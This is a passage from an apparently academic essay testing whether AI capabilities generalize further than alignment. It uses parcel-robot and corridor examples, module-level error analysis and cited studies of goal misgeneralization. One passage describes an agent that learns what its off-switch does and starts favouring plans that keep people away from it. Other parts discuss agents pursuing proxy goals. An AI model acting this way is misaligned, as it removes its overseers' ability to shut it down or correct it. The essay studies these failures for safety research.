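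The robot's goal depends on both its reward module and how the planner uses the module's predictions. The planner normally looks for plans with high predicted reward. If a programmer changed one sign in the planner so that it looked for low predicted reward instead, the robot would avoid delivering parcels, even though the reward module would still make the same predictions.

One could reply that the planner's rule never changes in practice, so the reward module is the only part of the goal that can go wrong. That is fair for PlaNet, and the reply is stronger once rewards stop. A robot working in an office where nobody sends it rewards gets no rewards that could correct its reward module. It will act on the module's predictions indefinitely, as one would expect it to act on a goal. The module is therefore closer to a belief while rewards keep arriving and closer to a goal after they stop.

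One robot may be trying to reach the addressee but can't tell that she has moved, while another is trying to reach the window desk regardless of who sits there. Both may assign a high reward to arriving at the window desk, and both will go there. The experimenter can rule out simple ignorance by making sure that the addressee's position is visible and that the latent state contains it. Otherwise, a wrong reward prediction shows only that the agent was missing information.

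A reward module that learns from people's ratings can also learn their beliefs about the dynamics. A rater who sees the robot reach the right door may give it a good mark because they expect a delivery to follow. The module then learns to predict reward for being at the door, which gives the robot less reason to go in. The error comes from confusing what is good in itself with what leads to something good.

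Finally, the reward module usually depends on the rest of the world model, as the pointer reply to the simplicity version assumes. So if a change in lighting makes the encoder output a bad state, the transition and reward modules will both receive it, and to an experimenter both will seem to fail at once.

### Capability outside the transition module

The planner adds capability that none of the learned modules contains. Two parcel robots with identical modules can differ greatly in capability if one searches 12 steps ahead and the other 60. Without a value module, only the second can plan a delivery 40 steps away, even though both predict everything correctly. An experimenter who measured only the modules would miss the first robot's failure.

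A hand-written planner keeps the same abilities under distribution shift because its code doesn't change, but the shift can make the problem too hard for it, for example by lengthening the route. In an actor-critic agent, a learned policy network takes the planner's place, and it can fail under shift in a different way.

Alignment can also depend on the transition module. If a robot with no off-switch in its world model learns what the switch does, its planner may start to favour plans that keep people away from the switch. The reward module's predictions for parcels haven't changed, so someone who looked for alignment only in that module would miss the problem. An improvement in capability has removed a behaviour that the developers counted as alignment, which is close to what Soares fears.

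"Alignment" may cover too many things to match to one module. Another commenter under Soares's post expects corrigibility to generalize really badly, ordinary values tolerably, and ways of weighing values against each other really well. A reward module for finding a coin or delivering a parcel has nothing to do with weighing values against each other, and typically little to do with corrigibility.

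### A corridor with eleven cells

The value module is the hardest to classify, and a small example shows why. An agent moves left or right, one cell at a time, along a corridor of eleven cells numbered 0 to 10. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the coin's cell, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The coin is always at cell 10 in training and at cell 2 in testing. During testing, the agent can see the coin, but its networks no longer learn.

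The transition module is perfect throughout, because a step to the left still moves the agent one cell to the left. The reward module still predicts a reward of 1 for entering cell 10 and 0 for entering cell 2, so it is wrong about both. (The end of the episode moves along with the coin. Some agents have a separate module to predict it, but here it counts as part of the reward.)

An agent that is $d$ steps from the coin and walks straight to it has a return of $0.9^{d-1}$. The value module learned this for a coin at cell 10, so its output for cell $x$ and the true optimal value in testing are

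$$\hat V(x) = 0.9^{\,9-x}, \qquad V^*(x) = 0.9^{\,|x-2|-1}.$$

At cell 5 the coin is three steps away, so the true value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The value module gives $0.9^4$, or about 0.656. The table compares several cells.

| Cell | Value module | True optimal value | Error | Direction implied by the module | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.430 | 1.000 | −0.570 | right | right |
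| 3 | 0.531 | 1.000 | −0.469 | right | left |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.810 | −0.154 | right | left |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | right | left |
| 7 | 0.810 | 0.656 | +0.154 | right | left |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.531 | +0.469 | right | left |

We can't tell from the size of the value module's error in a cell whether the agent will act well there. Cell 6 is halfway between the two coin positions, so the module's output there is exactly correct. But the agent chooses a direction by comparing the neighbouring cells, and the module gives cell 7 a higher value than cell 5 when it should be lower, which implies the opposite of the best action. At cell 1 the error is the largest in the table, but the agent moves in the correct direction and picks up the coin on its next step.

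An agent that starts at cell 5 walks to cell 10 and gets nothing. The reward module is wrong about two cells and the value module is wrong about almost all of them, but the value module did not generalize worse. Its values are exactly right for a coin at cell 10, so they are wrong only because of the error it shares with the reward module.

The value module can also be wrong for other reasons. If the coin stays at cell 10 but a wall is added between cells 7 and 8, the true value of cell 5 becomes 0. The value module still gives 0.656, although the reward module is perfect. If instead the corridor stays the same but the policy changes so that the agent waits one step after every move, the agent reaches the coin from cell 5 on the ninth step instead of the fifth, for a return of about 0.430. The value module would then be wrong even though neither the reward nor the dynamics had changed. A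 value error alone is therefore not evidence of a wrong goal or of a lack of capability.

An agent's goal can be split between its reward and value modules, so repairing one of them may not correct its behavior. Suppose we correct the reward module for the test but leave the value module as it was, and the agent plans from cell 5 with the combined score from PlaNet's suggested extension. With a horizon of two steps, it can't reach the coin within the plan. Going left scores $0.81 \times 0.531 \approx 0.430$ and going right scores $0.81 \times 0.810 \approx 0.656$, so it still walks away from the coin. With a horizon of three steps, going left reaches the coin and scores 0.81, while going right scores 0.656, so the agent walks toward the coin. The reward module determines what the agent pursues within the horizon and the value module determines what it pursues beyond that, so the planner sets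 how much each contributes to the goal.

### Agents without separate modules

A single network may also contain something like a goal and a world model. Ngo and colleagues point out that a model-free policy could implicitly represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations, but they say that how far existing policies do this is an open question. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) partly answered it for world models in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned its environment's dynamics, and that one can recover those dynamics from its policy.

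The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. It receives a goal as an input and chooses actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching the lift and then the third floor and then the desk, or a choice between sequences. The largest number of steps in any one sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of achieving any goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. For $n > 1$, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

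$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The experimenter gives the agent choices between two incompatible sub-goals and watches which it pursues. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the parcel robot pushes it. The robot can aim for the door to open at most four times in ten pushes, or for it to open more than four times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. The experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers in place of four to find where the robot's choice switches, which gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

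For a door that opens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. The bound is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. If the door opens once in a hundred pushes, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is more than the probability of 0.01. So the theorem allows a competent agent to be badly wrong about rare transitions, and these could be the special places that worry Kosoy.

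The method's assumptions are demanding, but it seems to tolerate some violations. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee gave no useful bound on the error. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

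For agents that optimize only for the next step (depth 1), the bound is trivial, and a second theorem shows that no other method could recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal the agent must reach immediately after its first action, whatever those probabilities are.

The theorem helps test only the capability side of the thesis. The experimenter supplies the goal, so the theorem doesn't show which goal an agent pursues when nobody supplies one. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained take no goal as input, so an experimenter can't question them this way.

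Recovering the goal requires inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine the reward only if we know the optimal policy in several environments. In the corridor, for example, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks cell 10 behave identically when the coin is always at cell 10, and we can tell them apart only by moving the coin. An experimenter therefore has to vary the environment to learn an agent's goal, whereas finding out what the agent knows about the dynamics requires varying the goals.

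The theorem also concerns new goals in a fixed environment, whereas most tests of the thesis change the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including causal knowledge. In its main form, the theorem recovers the true dynamics, up to the error bound, rather than the agent's beliefs about them. If somebody waxes the floor and the robot's beliefs become false, the robot will start failing its goals and the theorem may no longer apply. Richens and colleagues describe a more suitable variant, which assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own world model and recovers that model, including its mistakes.

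Interpretability researchers can also train a probe, a small model that reads features of the state from the network's activations. A probe can find knowledge that the agent fails to use. But it may need retraining after a distribution shift, so a probe's failure in the test environment doesn't prove that the agent's knowledge has failed too.

A trained network may not have a single goal. A commenter under Soares's post argues that nothing in the network determines where one agent ends and another begins. Different regions may specialize in different situations and come to represent different values, which must then be reconciled. Langosco and colleagues found a mild form of this in a game-playing agent whose actor and critic had learned different proxies. If this is common, an experimenter who finds a goal in one part of a network can't assume that the other parts share it.

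The table uses the earlier example of the agent that walks from cell 5 to cell 10 while the coin is at cell 2. The facts are the same in every row.

| Mapping | Reading of the walk to cell 10 | Bearing on the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| The transition module is capability and the reward module is the goal. | The agent's capability is intact and its goal is wrong. | Fits it |
| Both modules hold beliefs, and the goal is the planner's rule of seeking high predicted reward. | The agent has a false belief about where the reward is, and its goal is intact. | Counts against it |
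| As in the first row, but the value module is also a capability. | The goal and one capability failed together, from the same cause. | Gives no clear order |
| As in the first row, but the value module is also part of the goal. | The goal is wrong in two places, from one cause. | Fits it, but only as one failure |
| Only behaviour counts, as in the definition by Langosco and colleagues. | This is goal misgeneralization if "reach cell 10" is among the plausible goals. | Fits it |
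| Behaviour counts, and the agent must also be capable of the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues require. | This is goal misgeneralization only if a little further tuning would make the agent go to the coin. | Depends on a further test |

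## What each version predicts, and which results would count against it

The agent that walks to cell 10 when the coin is at cell 2 fits the thesis under several mappings, but an agent could easily do the same if the thesis were false. The coin was always at cell 10 in training, and a module with no data on a situation will often get it wrong, whatever the module predicts. A result is evidence for the thesis only if it is more likely under the thesis than under some rival explanation. Each version therefore needs a prediction that differs from those of its rivals, and a result that its supporters agree beforehand would count against it.

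The predictions below treat the transition module as the capability and the reward module as the goal, as is usual. They leave out the value module because its errors can come from either of the other two.

### The coverage hypothesis

The most serious rival is the coverage hypothesis, which says that each module fails where its training data were thin, whatever the module represents. Let $n_R(x)$ and $n_T(x)$ be the numbers of training examples that resemble a test situation $x$ in the respects that matter to the reward module and the transition module. Let $e_R(x)$ and $e_T(x)$ be the modules' errors there, on a common scale. According to the coverage hypothesis, one falling curve $f$ describes both modules:

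$$e_R(x) \approx f(n_R(x)), \qquad e_T(x) \approx f(n_T(x)).$$

If the thesis is true for some deeper reason, the reward module should do worse even where $n_R(x) = n_T(x)$.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue for the hypothesis as it applies to predicting transitions. They trained a model to predict video in 200 simulated control tasks. Its predictions often looked plausible but differed from what the simulator would have done, and on the four tasks they mapped, these errors clustered in rarely visited states. On ten tasks absent from training, the model's predictions were at first worse than repeating the last real frame. After they finetuned the whole model on 50 episodes per task, it beat that baseline with every kind of data they tried. This is good evidence that thin data cause errors, but it leaves open whether other factors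 matter, because they did not compare the model's errors about dynamics with its errors about reward at equal coverage.

The goal an agent learns also depends on which situations its training covers. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner of most training mazes. They call a maze distinguishing if a mouse that heads for the corner can miss the reward. When such mazes were rare in training, the mouse learned to go to the corner. With standard training, this stopped happening once about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In another environment, where a dish usually marked the cheese, 1% was enough.

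They also prove that rare counterexamples may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes is distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible average return by at most $\alpha$. Training that stops anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can therefore settle on this mouse whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if one maze in a hundred is distinguishing and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, reaching a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't rule this mouse out.

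Counting examples of each position and movement separately can make a task look well covered even when the data contain few examples of the combinations it needs. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested transition models on new tasks built from familiar parts. One model had learned from recordings of an expert pushing a block. The recordings included all the relevant positions and movements, but the expert nearly always moved towards the block when far from it. The model did poorly on a task that required avoiding the block.

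Nam and colleagues add that a model doesn't need data on every combination of variables. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the data only has to cover those. For example, how far the parcel robot rolls may depend on its wheel speed and the floor, but not on who sits by the window. Ten thousand deliveries to one desk can therefore teach the transition module a great deal about rolling, while giving the reward module data on only one position of the addressee.

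By this way of counting, the corridor experiment can't distinguish the thesis from the coverage hypothesis, because both predict that the reward module will fail and the transition module won't. The transition module has plenty of relevant data, since moving the coin doesn't change how steps work, but the reward module has none for a coin at cell 2.

The coverage hypothesis also becomes impossible to refute if experimenters decide after the run which examples count as similar, because they can then blame any failure on a lack of similar examples. They have to define similarity before the run. If one module then does consistently worse than another with the same number of similar examples, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

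### Feedback that reaches only one module

The feedback version predicts a gap between the modules only when the agent gets feedback about the dynamics but not about the reward in new situations. Suppose the parcel robot trains on two floors and keeps learning on a third. The modules should do equally well there if the robot receives both next states and rewards, but the reward module should do worse if it receives only next states. Finding an equally large gap when the robot receives rewards, or no gap when it doesn't, would count against this version.

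The coverage hypothesis also predicts this pattern. The set-up nearly guarantees that the coverage hypothesis will hold, whether or not the thesis does, because a module that receives the right answers on the third floor will usually beat one that doesn't. If the experimenter reversed the second condition, so that the robot received rewards but no next states, the transition module would probably do worse, and nobody would conclude that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. The controversial part of the feedback version is the claim that, when companies train advanced AI, the missing answers will mostly be about goals. An experiment on a small agent can't test that claim, because the experimenter chooses which answers are missing.

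The mouse experiments help define equal supervision. The mouse received a correct reward in every maze but still learned the wrong goal when mazes that distinguished it from the right one were rare. So a correct reward at every step isn't enough to make supervision equal. The two modules also need similar numbers of examples that rule out wrong answers.

A better test is to vary the accuracy of the feedback and keep the amount constant. A rater could give the parcel robot full marks whenever a delivery looks right on camera. The feedback version implies that more examples of this kind won't repair the reward module, whereas a hypothesis that counts only examples implies that they will. A module that fits wrong answers will reproduce them, so its failure to improve would be unsurprising, but it would show that coverage isn't the only factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward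 in the distinguishing mazes, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases.

### Simple rewards in complicated worlds

The simplicity version predicts that the function with the shorter description will extrapolate further, whichever module learns it. Many benchmarks have complicated physics and a reward that depends on only one object, so in those the reward module should stay accurate further from the training data than the transition module.

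The simplicity version predicts that the reward module will hold up better in these benchmarks, even though that result looks like evidence against the thesis. If the reward module fails first, the result counts against the simplicity version. Anyone who presents that failure as support for the thesis, as it may appear to be, must be relying on another version and should have said which one before the run.

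A fair test would use four environments, combining two rewards with two kinds of building. The parcel robot earns ten points per delivery, either always or with a list of exceptions for funerals, leaks and so on. The building has either plain floors, or waxed floors and doors that stick under complicated conditions. If the simplicity version is right, the module with the longer function to learn should fail first in the two mixed environments, where only the reward or only the building is complicated. If the reward module fails first in all four, or if length makes no difference at equal coverage, as the coverage hypothesis predicts, that would count against the simplicity version.

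The experimenter can't compute the shortest description of a function, but can use a practical substitute, such as the size of the smallest network that can learn the function accurately from the agent's latent state, given ample data from all situations. Starting from the latent state matters because of the pointer reply, since "reach the coin" is a short rule for an agent whose latent state already contains the coin's position and a much longer one for an agent that starts from raw pixels.

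Nam and colleagues found something that resembles the predicted effect, but only among transition models. They gave some models the true positions of all objects to rule out encoder errors as the cause. Planning worked as well as before or better on new tasks that involved moving through free space, but prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than on the original task when the new tasks involved handling objects. Free movement presumably has a shorter description than contact, which fits the simplicity version.

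But the coverage hypothesis can also explain this difference. In free space, a model can learn the effect of each factor separately and recombine them. During contact, the effect of an action depends on how everything is arranged, so the data have to cover many more combinations. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to add contact data until the coverage was equal and see whether the difference remained.

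### Copies that differ only in their random seed

The free-parameter version predicts that if an experimenter trains several copies of an agent and changes only the random seed, the copies will disagree more about reward than about dynamics in new situations. It also predicts that the reward errors will be coherent, with each faulty copy consistently favouring some proxy.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind on more than 1,000 agents. They trained 100 of them to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although they differed only in their random seed. Most remained competent, judged against the roughly 4 steps a trained agent needs to reach an object and the roughly 96 needed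 by one that moves at random. The agents' preferences depended on how they detected colour. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so agents could learn to detect the yellow line through either colour channel, and those that used the green channel apparently went for the green line.

This supports the idea that training can determine an agent's skill without determining its goal. But the experiment measured whole policies, and moving through a 5-by-5-cell maze was equally easy in training and in testing, so it barely tested whether the agents' knowledge of the dynamics could fail. Skill and goal also weren't always clearly separate. In a later test with black backgrounds, agents that preferred a red line to a green one lost some of their competence.

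For reward modules, the closest evidence comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, using five seeds for the initial training on general text and five for the finetuning on judgements of quality. The copies were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But when pairs of copies with different seeds for the initial training each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time in two of the tasks, summarization and dialogue.

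Yet the copies also shared some mistakes. Policies trained against them wrote summaries that were too long when the reward was for quality and too short when it was for factual accuracy. Combining several reward models didn't fix this, because they all had similar faults. So one part of the prediction can hold without the other. If every copy learns the same proxy, the copies will agree with each other and all be wrong, so low disagreement alone doesn't refute the free-parameter version. A reward module would count against it if its copies agreed at least as well as the transition module's and their errors didn't favour any recognizable proxy.

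One kind of disagreement should be removed before anyone counts it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, one can add any amount $C(x)$ to its scores for prompt $x$ without changing a single comparison:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x).$$

Two copies can give very different scores and still rank every pair of answers identically. That difference comes from how the scores are defined and doesn't indicate a difference in goals. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the scores near zero. An experimenter can also compare rankings instead of scores.

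Finding disagreement about reward isn't enough, because transition models that agree on the training data may also disagree on new combinations, as Nam and colleagues stress. The test has to compare the two modules in situations that are equally unfamiliar to both. How those situations are chosen also matters. An experimenter who looks for a proxy and then breaks its link with the reward guarantees that at least one plausible goal will fail, but does nothing similar to the dynamics. This is why the moved-coin result is nearly true by construction. Adding a matching ambiguity to the dynamics by hand would overcorrect, because it would remove the asymmetry that the free-parameter version asserts. It would be better to draw new situations by a rule that doesn't depend on proxies, and keep those in which the two modules have similar coverage.

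### Learning while the reward is hidden

The self-correction version predicts that further experience with the reward hidden will reduce the transition module's errors but not the reward module's. Much of this is also true by construction, because the agent still observes the next state after each step, so only the transition module gets new data to train on. The coverage hypothesis again predicts the same result.

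The agent may direct its own learning about the dynamics. Hansen and Wang used their model's uncertainty to choose which actions to try in unfamiliar tasks, collecting 50 episodes per task. After finetuning, planning with the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Data from human players or expert policies gave 0.362. An agent could similarly search for uncertain rewards, for instance by going where several copies of its reward module disagree. But while the reward remained hidden, the agent couldn't learn which copy was right by going there.

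The prediction could be wrong, because the reward module takes its input from the encoder. Suppose the parcel robot confuses the addressee with a colleague in a similar coat. With more experience of the office, the encoder may learn to tell them apart, and the reward predictions could improve without any new rewards. This would count against the self-correction version and in favour of the pointer reply, as would a transition module that kept its errors despite the new experience. If neither happens, the self-correction version has passed a rather easy test. The original argument is also about an agent that notices its own mistakes and decides to fix them, whereas here a training algorithm makes the corrections.

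### Judging what the agent can't predict

If the reverse thesis is true, the reward module should still rank outcomes correctly in situations where the transition module can no longer predict them. To test this, the experimenter has to give the reward module real outcomes, so that it doesn't inherit the transition module's mistakes. The thesis gains support if, under some shift, the robot can't foresee where it will slide but still scores a parcel in the addressee's hands higher than one under a cabinet. If the rankings fail while the predictions are still accurate, that counts against the thesis.

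Ranking two outcomes is easier than predicting one exactly, and a random guess ranks half the pairs correctly. An experiment that scored the transition module on exact predictions and the other module on rankings would therefore favour the reverse thesis by construction. The transition module needs an equally easy task, such as choosing which of two states followed an action.

The choice of outcomes matters just as much, because a planner tends to find outcomes that the reward module misjudges. Eisenstein and colleagues found that after they trained a language model against one of their reward models, the reward models agreed less about its answers. A test should therefore report rankings of random outcomes separately from rankings of outcomes that a planner selects. The reverse thesis is mainly about random outcomes, but the planner's selections matter more to the fears behind the original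 thesis.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge also thinks that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or not being able to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. This suggests that few of the parcel robot's failed deliveries should come from a wrong reward prediction. But people who mistake a bad situation for a good one won't report it as a problem, which makes the observation weaker evidence.

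The table sets the five predictions against the coverage hypothesis.

| Version | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Coverage hypothesis on the same test | True by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The reward module falls behind only where next states are informative and rewards are missing or wrong. | The gap is as large under equal supervision, or absent under unequal supervision. | Same prediction for missing rewards. More data should help even if the rewards are wrong. | Largely |
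| Simplicity | The module with the longer function to learn fails first. With a one-object reward and complex physics, that is the transition module. | The module with the shorter function fails first at equal coverage. | Length makes no difference at equal coverage. | No |
| Free-parameter | Retrained copies disagree more about reward than about dynamics, and reward errors favour proxies. | Copies agree about reward at least as well as about dynamics, and reward errors favour no proxy. | Disagreement is similar at equal coverage. | Yes, if the experimenter only breaks a proxy. No, if the shift is neutral and coverage is equal. |
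| Self-correction | With the reward hidden, experience reduces transition errors but not reward errors. | Reward errors shrink as well, or transition errors persist. | Same prediction. | Largely, except for repairs through the encoder |
| Reverse thesis | The reward module ranks real outcomes correctly after the transition module has stopped predicting them. | Rankings fail while predictions are still accurate. | The module with thinner data fails first. | Yes, if only the reward module gets the easier task |

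### When a better transition module does harm

The warning from Ngo and colleagues that a better transition module can do harm when the reward module is biased may look like a test of the thesis. Some simple arithmetic shows when the harm occurs. Let $q$ be the probability that the parcel robot reaches the desk it is planning to reach, and let $u$ be the true worth of a delivery to that desk. If a failed trip is worth nothing, the expected result is

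$$\mathbb{E}[G] = q\,u.$$

Suppose delivering a confidential parcel to the addressee is worth 10, and leaving it at the wrong desk is worth −5. A better transition module raises $q$ from 0.3 to 0.9. If the reward module correctly favours the addressee, the expected result rises from 3 to 9. If it favours the wrong desk, the expected result falls from −1.5 to −4.5. Tripling $q$ triples the expected result in both cases, so the better transition module does harm when $u$ is negative.

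Many benchmarks give no penalty for reaching the wrong place. The expected result with a biased reward module is then close to zero at any level of skill, and greater skill can lower it only by removing accidental successes. If a skidding robot ended up beside the addressee on one failed trip in twenty, the same improvement would reduce the expected result from 0.35 to 0.05. An experimenter who wants to see the effect clearly should choose an environment that penalizes reaching the wrong goal.

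A drop in return wouldn't show that capabilities generalize further than alignment. The predicted drop depends on a biased reward module, while the thesis is about whether the reward module becomes biased while the transition module still works. If the experimenter adds the bias by hand, the drop follows from the arithmetic. If the bias arose in training, the drop helps to reveal it, but a bias due to sparse data would lower return in the same way as one due to a deeper asymmetry. The test measures a consequence of the gap that both the thesis and the coverage hypothesis predict. A rise in return would be more informative, since it would suggest that the reward module wasn't harmfully biased in the situations tested.

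Experimenters also have to check that the transition module improved in a way that matters for planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which introduces a software platform for research on world models, found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan succeeded. On a block-pushing task, the errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shifts. Nam and colleagues saw prediction improve on a new navigation task while planning got worse for the models that worked from images. Improvements in prediction and planning matched more closely on object-handling tasks, probably because those leave fewer ways to succeed. A refuting result defined only as "the transition module's error exceeds a threshold" could therefore occur in an agent that plans well. It's safer to require a change in both the error and the return.

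### What Soares says he wouldn't count

In a footnote to his 2022 essay, Soares has an imaginary critic ask whether his claim is unfalsifiable. He answers that he is naming in advance some things he wouldn't consider negative evidence, partly so that he can refer back to the footnote when people later ask him to change his mind. His example is that GPT models can learn to answer moral questions as well as any others, which he considers weak evidence in either direction.

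He also says that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model of the sharp left turn. So could seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability without such a turn, though he can't specify these thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He says people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, and he calls this an inconvenient property of his model.

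Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) have since made the same charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that the book's title led them to expect plenty of evidence that building such an AI would kill everyone, but they don't find it.

The exclusion seems fair. Soares stated it publicly in advance, which is better than waiting for good answers and then explaining them away. It also follows from his view that an AI can know what people value without wanting it. Someone who holds that view can't consistently treat correct answers about values as evidence of good motives.

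The positive side is much less satisfactory. Soares will recognize the threshold only when he sees it, so experimenters have no defined threshold to test for. His claim is falsifiable in principle, but the one decisive observation would come after the danger. In another footnote, he greatly extends the exclusion. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. If no good result before the turn can count against the thesis, the exclusion does protect it from contrary evidence.

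That insulation has a cost for supporters of the thesis, too. Write $H$ for the thesis and $E$ for a good result, such as a small agent whose goal survives a shift. By the laws of probability,

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

If one result of a test wouldn't change the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite result can't change it either. So anyone who would dismiss an agent that goes for the moved coin as evidence against the hypothesis can't cite an agent that misses the coin as evidence for it. Soares doesn't rest his case on such agents, but people who do should first say how much the opposite result would have lowered their confidence.

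The predictions for the separate versions avoid some of this vagueness, but neither Soares nor Yudkowsky has committed to them. If experiments refuted the simplicity version, Soares could still rely on the free-parameter version, but the thesis should then seem somewhat less likely because it would have lost one of the reasons for it.

### How far a result should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For the thesis $H$ and the coverage hypothesis $C$, a result $E$ changes the odds as follows:

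$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid C)}.$$

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose somebody treats the thesis and the coverage hypothesis as the only possible explanations and gives each a probability of 0.50. An experimenter moves the coin, and the reward module fails while the transition module keeps working. This result might have a probability of 0.9 under the thesis. It might have a probability of 0.85 under the coverage hypothesis, because the reward module had no data on coins in other places. The result multiplies the odds of the thesis by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.51.

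Suppose the experimenter runs a balanced test, in which the situation is chosen neutrally and both modules have equal coverage. Under the coverage hypothesis, the reward module has a 0.5 probability of failing first. If that probability is 0.8 under the thesis, each test in which the reward module fails first multiplies the odds of the thesis against the coverage hypothesis by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each contrary result multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

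| Results, starting from 0.50 | Odds for the thesis | Probability of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| One moved-coin test that fits the thesis | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Five independent moved-coin tests that fit | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Five independent balanced tests that fit | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| Four balanced tests that fit and one contrary | 2.62 | 0.72 |
| Three balanced tests that fit and two contrary | 0.66 | 0.40 |

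It would take about 41 moved-coin results to provide as much evidence as five balanced ones. A result against the thesis also counts for more than a result in its favor, so three results for it and two against leave it less likely than it was at the start.

This multiplication is valid only if the tests are independent. Five random seeds run in the same maze also share the encoder and any mistake in the count of examples. If all five were certain to give the same result, they would count as only one test, and the probability would be 0.62 instead of 0.91.

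Supporters of the thesis also have to commit to the figure of 0.8 before the run. If they commit only to 0.6, a contrary result counts less against the thesis, because it multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.4. But five fitting results would then raise the probability to only 0.71.

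## Comparing modules fairly: units, swaps and choice of shift

A balanced test needs a rule for deciding which module failed first. The coverage hypothesis assumed such a rule by putting the errors $e_R$ and $e_T$ on a common scale, but measured errors have no common scale. Suppose the parcel robot's transition module has an error of 0.3 on a new floor and its reward module has an error of 0.02. The first number might be a squared distance between latent states and the second a squared difference in points. If an engineer doubled every number in the latent state and adjusted the other networks to match, the transition error would quadruple but the robot would behave exactly as before. Awarding 100 points per parcel instead of 10 would multiply the reward error by 100. Nam and colleagues advise caution even when comparing transition models with each other if they predict in different spaces.

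Dividing each module's error by its error in training removes the units, but it makes a trivial increase in error look terrible if the module was nearly perfect. An error that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has grown tenfold, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has only doubled.

Raw error can mislead even about a single module. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) started with a transition model of the cart and pole that gave a planner a score of 176. They then adjusted the model's last layer to lower that score, with a large penalty if its predictions on held-out data got worse. The altered model predicted slightly better than the original, but the planner scored only 98 with it. They had to search for this model, so the result doesn't show that this usually happens, only that it can.

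Something similar can happen with rewards. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) trained the reward module of DreamerV3, a later agent of the same family as PlaNet, on rewards spread over neighbouring time steps. In the survival game Crafter, this improved the module's predictions for 15 of 19 achievements. But the agent played worse than before with two of the three ways of spreading the reward, perhaps because the module now predicted rewards that never came.

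To compare the modules, an experimenter therefore has to convert their errors into something that both affect, such as value or return.

### From module errors to value errors

Fix a policy and let $V(s)$ be its true value. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the value it would have if the world behaved exactly as the reward and transition modules predict. (This is not the output $\hat V$ of a value module, which can have errors of its own.) Write $R$ and $P$ for the true rewards and transition probabilities under the policy, and $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ for the modules' versions. Then

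$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s'), \qquad \tilde V(s) = \hat R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, \tilde V(s').$$

Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract $\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, \tilde V(s')$. With $\Delta R = \hat R - R$ and $\Delta P = \hat P - P$, the result is

$$\tilde V(s) - V(s) = \Delta R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Delta P(s' \mid s)\, \tilde V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\left[\tilde V(s') - V(s')\right].$$

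The last term is the same value error one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

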